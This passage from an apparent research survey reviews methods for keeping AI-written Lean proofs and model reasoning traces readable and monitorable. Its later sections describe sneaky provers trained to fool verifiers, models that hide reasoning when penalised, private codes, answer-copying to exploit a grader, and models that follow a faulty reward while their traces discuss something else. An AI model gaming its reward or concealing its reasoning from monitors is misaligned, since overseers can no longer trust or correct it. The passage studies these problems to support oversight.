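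OpenAI similarly put the statements in separate files when it released ten machine-written Lean proofs in 2026. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the files and found 379 times as much proof as statement, so a reader who trusts Lean needs to read only about 0.26% of the code. Lean checks each proof against its statement, so a statement can't become outdated unnoticed, as a comment or an entry in the debug information can.

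Short statements can still be hard to check. A person can read 223 lines of Lean quickly, but confirming that they express a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes requires a specialist in his field who also reads Lean fluently. According to OpenAI's records, no such specialist had checked the statements. A reader who understands only the statement learns that the theorem is true but not why.

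### Shortening AI-written proofs

To explain a proof itself, somebody has to rewrite it. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite Lean proofs. They started with proofs from models rewarded only for correctness, and they describe these proofs as convoluted and full of redundant steps. One, for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as its counterpart in ordinary mathematical language.

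In the reinforcement-learning version, the reward for a valid rewrite is the share of the proof it removes. Cutting a proof from 300 tokens to 75 gives a reward of 0.75, and a rewrite that Lean rejects gets zero. Comments and line breaks are not counted, and a long name counts the same as a short one. This removes the incentive to shorten names but adds no incentive to choose good ones.

The best results came from a version of the model trained on its own successful rewrites. It produced many candidates, kept the shortest valid one and repeated the process on it. This shortened proofs on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, by 87% on average, and proofs of harder problems from the Putnam competition for university students by 57%. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) later reached 88% and 70% on the same proofs by giving a general model a searchable collection of rewriting strategies.

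Shortening a proof can make it slower to check. Two thirds of the shortened Putnam proofs ran more than 10% faster, but a few became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case. When Lu and colleagues chose strategies without regard to speed, the checking time for miniF2F proofs roughly doubled on average, mainly because of a few extreme cases. When they favoured strategies known to save time, checking time fell by 30% instead.

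Both teams present readability as a reason for shortening proofs, but neither tested whether readers found the shorter proofs easier to read. Deleting a step that does nothing almost certainly helps, but a proof can also get shorter by handing the argument to an automatic routine. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that treats the two directions of an "if and only if" statement separately. The length-optimized version replaces both arguments with automation, so the reader no longer sees how either direction works.

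Ahuja and colleagues also trained a model to increase modularity, which they measured as the number of independent subproofs. In one example, a one-line proof became a much longer one with two subproofs, `h_1` and `h_2`. `h_1` only restates, for this case, a library result that the original proof used directly. The modularity score went up, but the reader has more to read and learns little from the addition. The researchers call their measures proxies and did not ask maintainers which versions they preferred.

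Length is also a poor way to tell AI-written proofs from human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that OpenAI's proofs were longer than Mathlib's, but no longer than those in human research projects, which have not been through Mathlib's review. OpenAI's proofs stood out only in their number of intermediate claims. If one OpenAI proof and one human research proof were picked at random, the OpenAI proof would state more claims about 79% of the time. Some of those claims may be clutter, but readers may need others to follow the proof, and removing either kind improves a length score.

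*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out meaningful fragments of a proof, turns them into general statements, proves those, and then rewrites the original proof to use them. In one Putnam problem, the original proof used dozens of lines to show that a particular set is compact. The system instead proved a general fact about when a sequence converges, after which a library theorem gave the compactness in one line. This shortened the whole proof from 86 lines to 52, although length was not the goal.

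On 96 Putnam problems, an AI judge rated the system's proofs 4.18 for human readability, compared with 3.67 for those of a strong coding agent that had also been told to restructure the proofs. The files shrank by only 6.5% on average, so most of the gain can't have come from cutting text. There is little evidence from human readers. In a review of 28 problems, human reviewers and the AI judge preferred the same version 75% of the time. The average score also obscures failures. In a follow-up test, it improved even though the system lost 52% of comparisons and won 39%.

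Competition still tends to reward what is easy to measure. The Lean Refactor Arena, a November 2026 contest, scored proofs on their length, the computation needed to check them, and whether they work in other versions of Lean. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that cut length by 62% and checking computation by 77%. The team even changed the layout of its proofs because a line break in one place added a token.

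### Which methods protect readability

Most of these methods protect a correlate of readability, and an optimizer can improve the correlate without helping the reader:

| Method | What it protects | How the result can still be hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | Short code | Dense tricks replace plain steps |
| Learned readability measure | Features of code that people rated highly | Blank lines and comments that explain nothing |
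| Changing goals or connection costs | Separate parts | The parts have no names or obvious purpose |
| Learned library | Reusable functions | Functions have vague names or only one use |
| Shortening a finished proof | Few tokens | Automation hides the argument |
| AI judge | Versions that reviewers would prefer | The judge is inconsistent, and nobody has tested it as a reward |
| Source code or statement kept alongside | The readable text itself | The optimized part stays unreadable |

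Keeping the source code is the most dependable of these because it doesn't require measuring readability. But it works only if a person wrote a readable version first. For a proof found by a machine, someone has to write that version afterwards, which can be quick when experts are interested. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, five mathematicians produced a digested and checked version of one AI result within a day.

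## Ways of keeping reasoning text readable

Unlike a compiled program, a reasoning trace has no earlier readable version to go back to, so developers have to influence what the model writes or get another model to rewrite it.

### Staying close to readable text

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the ratio of readable to unreadable correct traces from before training. Few experiments vary only the penalty and then measure readability, and a small penalty does not guarantee readable text. In the OpenAI experiment on prover-verifier games described below, a model's solutions started out readable but became largely unintelligible despite a small penalty.

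A stronger penalty might lower the reward the model can reach. Sullivan and Koller prove a version of this. They define language drift as

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P_{human}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

the average divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt $x$ and what the model writes, counting trace and answer together. Their theorem states that for any cap on drift, there is a looser cap that allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers can't make the reasoning of the most advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance.

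The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because this definition of drift includes changes in the answers. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, whichever trace they write. A model writes exactly the same traces but gets the answer wrong with probability $\delta$. Its drift is

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{\delta} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{1-\delta}.$$

This is 0.37 if the model errs once in a thousand attempts and 1.06 if once in a million, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear. Yet the traces are word for word what people would write. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift may lie entirely in the answers. They still count it as language drift, because a trace that used to lead to a wrong answer now leads to a right one and so has changed its meaning. On very hard problems, a correct argument may also be rare in human writing yet easy to read. Sullivan and Koller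 have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

Trainers can also have a model imitate readable solutions. Sullivan and Koller compared this with outcome reward in the arithmetic experiments mentioned earlier. To measure readability, they gave three other small models increasingly long portions of each trace, without the question, and had them predict the trace's final answer.

| Model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after outcome reward | Which traces were easier to follow |
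|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% | 23% | Imitation |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24% | 12% | Imitation |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 79% | About the same |

For Llama and Gemma, imitation produced better accuracy and readability, and its traces remained easier to follow when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, imitation alone would have lowered accuracy by 16 points without improving readability. In another test, copies of the same model from different training runs read each other's traces. Llama and Gemma copies were worse at this when trained on outcome reward than when trained by imitation. This suggests that each run drifted in its own direction, so a copy from another run is not a dependable interpreter of a model's reasoning.

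These experiments used imitation without reinforcement learning, whereas developers usually combine the two. Yu and colleagues combined them and found that the traces became more useful for reaching the answer, but they did not measure readability.

Training a model on valid traces also doesn't ensure that it writes valid traces on harder problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that learned only from valid solutions to artificial arithmetic problems. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Many of these invalid traces looked plausible, so a reader who judged them by style would miss the errors. The paper also questions earlier evidence that such models learn by themselves to calculate only what a problem requires. Those models had learned from traces without unnecessary steps, so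 they may have copied the habit.

Filtering means removing unreadable traces before they train the next model. If 10% of the traces contain odd wording and a filter removes nine out of ten of them, about 1.1% of the remaining traces are odd. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The developers changed other parts of the training data at the same stage, so we can't tell how much the filter helped. A filter removes only what it can detect. It could easily remove "disclaim disclaim synergy", but it would probably keep a fluent sentence in which "watchers" has a new meaning. If the next model then trains on outcome reward, its wording can drift again.

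### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Prover-verifier games reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The prover writes a solution, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how convincing it is. Before each attempt, the prompt tells the prover to be helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky one should convince it with wrong solutions.

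The goal is completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that real models will reach the equilibrium.

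Training goes in rounds, and each round starts with fresh copies of both models:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, on different problems and in both roles.

To compute the prover's reward, the software subtracts the average verifier score for the problem from each solution's score. When the result, $v'$, is positive, the solution earns $v'$ if it fits the prover's role and $-v'$ if it doesn't. All other solutions get -1. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2, so the first solution earns 2 if it is correct and -2 if it is wrong. The other three get -1 even if they are correct, so a muddled correct solution can earn as little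 as a wrong one.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult examples. In early rounds, its solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. The verifiers also became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, the provers needed more and more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

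### What happened to human readers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same kind of prover only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve the problem in several ways within each solution, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from the starting model, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

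This is strong evidence against the prediction that reasoning stays readable if it starts out readable. The starting model had learned from human-written mathematics, and training included a small KL penalty for diverging from it. The solutions had padding as well as drift, and at about 8,000 steps accuracy dropped sharply because they had reached the maximum length.

Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the same training that produces clear solutions also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

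The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they may have overstated the trade-off, because they could have stopped the correctness-only training at an earlier, more readable stage, though they had no principled way to choose when.

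Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in its own initial training. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. A very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The exact limits are uncertain because the researchers did not tune every size equally well.

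The reward formula mattered too. Under one alternative, any solution that fitted the prover's role earned a higher reward than any that didn't. The verifier did not become consistently harder to fool under this formula, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the arithmetic. An existing reward model, a network that scores the quality of a model's outputs, may not be a good substitute for a trained verifier. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports that the scores of open reward models did not track how much a trace helped weaker models.

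These results all come from one set of easy problems with known answers. The human test measured whether people could judge a solution quickly, which is narrower than whether they understood it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes another way to use a verifier, called Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier queries the trained model about each answer it gives. This protects users even when training has failed, but it requires a checking procedure that someone can write down.

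### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to explain the result. Kim and Lee tried this with three models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. As in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for a wrong answer. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, and the solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a weak model by current standards.

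| Model | Accuracy on school arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator therefore removed almost all of the tax, but this required training and running another model. The single prover may be an unfairly weak comparison. Kim and Lee note that it had to write its proof without reasoning first, which could also explain its low accuracy.

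The paper calls a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution. On test problems, 99.8% of translations did. Neither the reward nor the paper's theorem requires the translation to follow the same steps. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator could write a valid argument that the solver never used, and the translation would still count as faithful.

A reader can check the answer using only the translation, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. To learn how the solver reached its answer, the reader still has to read the original trace, which the translator doesn't change. Kim and Lee found that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they did not test them on people.

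### Rewarding traces that say more about the answer

Penalizing particular content in reasoning traces can teach a model to conceal its reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward based on the mutual information between trace and output, which doesn't single out any content. Mutual information here measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

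The training software samples 16 traces $z_1, \ldots, z_{16}$ for the same prompt $x$, each with its own output. For trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, it estimates

$$\hat I_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right).$$

Suppose the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after the trace that led to it and 0.05 after each of the other 15 traces. The average across all 16 is about 0.097, so the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the trace contains only "Output code", the output may be equally likely after all 16 traces, in which case the estimate is zero. The software divides the estimate by the length of the output, rescales it, limits its size and adds it to the ordinary reward.

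The formula has two weaknesses. If the model confidently gives the same answer in all 16 attempts at an easy question, even an excellent trace scores close to zero. The probabilities also come from the model itself, so a trace written in a private code would score well as long as the model could use it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that such codes are possible and recommend further work on preventing them.

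They first tested the reward on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the mathematics task, for example, any negative number counted as correct. An AI judge then rated coverage and legibility from 0 to 4. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every run, while coverage varied widely:

| Task | Coverage with the task reward only | Coverage with mutual information added |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.81 | 2.60 |
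| Hard mathematics | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Stating theorems in Lean | 0.98 | 2.47 |

The runs in the last column also included a reward from a monitor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new mutual-information reward. With the monitor's reward but without the new one, coverage in mathematics was already 3.27. The new reward made a large difference in the other two tasks.

A model could also raise its score by copying the answer into its trace. To test whether a model would do this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on hard science questions for 500 steps. In some prompts, they told the model that the grader gave higher scores to traces from which it could predict the answer. In others, they explained the scoring formula and how to exploit it.

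| Reward | Prompt | Accuracy | Legibility | Coverage | Traces with two or more copies of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ordinary | 91.4% | 3.98 | 3.82 | 0.6% |
| Answers only | Explains the formula | 89.8% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 2.0% |
| Mutual information | Ordinary | 81.6% | 3.94 | 3.81 | 3.8% |
| Mutual information | States the preference | 91.3% | 3.96 | 3.52 | 55.1% |
| Mutual information | Explains the formula | 90.0% | 3.95 | 3.81 | 26.0% |

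The model trained only on answers still scored 3.98 for legibility, so the new reward had almost no room to improve it. With the ordinary prompt, the reward lowered accuracy by nearly ten points with no benefit. This loss did not occur with the other two prompts, so it may not be a general effect.

Copying became common when the prompt stated the preference, and coverage fell, but the judge classed only about 1% of traces as deliberate attempts to exploit the grader. The formula also compares traces for the same question, so copying earns little when the other traces lead to the same answer.

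The score of 3.98 doesn't necessarily contradict Kirchner and colleagues, whose model became unintelligible when trained only for correctness. Their model trained for thousands of steps instead of 500, and their readers were people with 45 seconds per solution. An AI judge can read a long, repetitive solution without running out of time, so it may be less sensitive to padding.

### Restoring what compression removed

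In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use mutual information in a separate training stage that doesn't reward correct answers. They change the method by capping the reward, so the model gains nothing from making its most informative traces more informative, and training focuses on the less informative ones. They also add a term that limits how far the model can change the output that follows from a given trace. This discourages the model from giving existing words a private meaning but leaves it free to write different traces.

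They applied this stage to the compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B described earlier, to win back what it had lost in its combined score for coverage and legibility. The results after compression and recovery were:

| Test | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original → compressed → recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 56% | 80% | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% |
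| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42% | 82% | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 24% | 73% | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% |

Accuracy rose on all three tests but did not return to its original level. On science questions, the model regained more than half of the lost score while giving up only a fifth of the savings, so much of the text that compression had removed was evidently unnecessary for a good score.

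In one example, a multiple-choice question about neural networks, the compressed trace describes many of the options as false and H as true. The recovered trace covers the options one by one and includes short reasons for most of them, such as "F false (can train on small data)". The notes are still clipped, but a reader can check more of the reasoning.

Two other AI judges also rated the recovered traces on science questions better than the compressed ones. Removing copied answers from the traces hardly changed the scores. However, a simpler reward for every token in the trace was competitive in this experiment, so much of the benefit may come from letting the model write more. The model would also get this simpler reward for padding.

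Anwar and colleagues also tested the second term separately, in one of the few experiments that remove a closeness constraint and change nothing else. Without it, accuracy on science questions was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, traces were 1,931 tokens long instead of 515, and the combined score was 0.21 lower. The constraint helped, but it applied to the outputs and not to the wording of the traces, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary KL penalty would affect readability.

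### Telling the model what the reward favours

A readable trace can also leave out what training has taught the model to do. Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied this in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The trained models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much.

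Yan and Hewitt suspected that models mainly discuss what is in the prompt, so they put a description of the reward there. Their method, Reward Description Training, doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

1. Train the model normally and save samples of its outputs, with their rewards, every 10 steps.
2. Pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most. Show their outputs and rewards to another language model, which proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
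3. Add each description to the original model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train the original model again. Half of the samples for each prompt include the description. The model then learns to produce the well-rewarded samples from the prompt without the description.

The third step helps reject bad guesses, because an accurate description should help a model earn more reward. For the word-limit task, the chosen description was "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." The last step includes the description in only half of the samples because, when every sample included it, nearly every trace mentioned the reward, so training couldn't favour the traces that did.

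The researchers tested three models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B, on three tasks. Two of the tasks were comparing two answers, where the reward favoured text by Google's Gemini, and writing code, where it favoured programs that failed some of the tests. A monitor caught 18% of the cases in which normally trained models followed the faulty reward, compared with 85% after the new training.

The method requires a second training run and causes more false alarms. In the answer-comparison task, a correct reward favoured giving equal scores to answers that people had liked equally. The description stated that the model should aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor then flagged models that had learned the intended behaviour. The method can also change the model's behaviour. On the word-limit task, GPT-OSS-120B exceeded the limit in 45% of cases instead of 100%.

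Yan and Hewitt did not measure readability. A reward description adds missing information to a trace, but the method does not stop ordinary words from changing meaning.

### Routes, costs and scale

Few of these methods have a known cost at the scale of current models:

| Method | Which route it counters | Measured cost | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift, if the reference model writes readably | No separate measurement | GPT-4 family, where a small penalty did not prevent the loss |
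| Imitating readable traces | Drift, and padding if the examples are concise | Used instead of outcome reward: from 12 points more accurate to 16 less | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Filtering traces | Drift and padding that the filter recognises | No separate measurement | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters |
| Language-consistency reward | Drift into other languages | Slightly lower coding scores | 7 billion parameters in the controlled test |
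| Prover-verifier game | Drift and padding | Accuracy of about 60% instead of 80% | GPT-4 family |
| Separate translator | Potentially all three, but only in the translation | 0.1 points of accuracy, plus another model | 7 billion parameters |
| Mutual-information reward during training | Compression | Up to 10 points of accuracy, depending on the prompt | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Mutual-information training after compression | Compression | About 20 to 30% of the token savings | GPT-OSS-120B |
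| Reward Description Training | None directly: it adds missing information | A second training run and more false alarms | GPT-OSS-120B |
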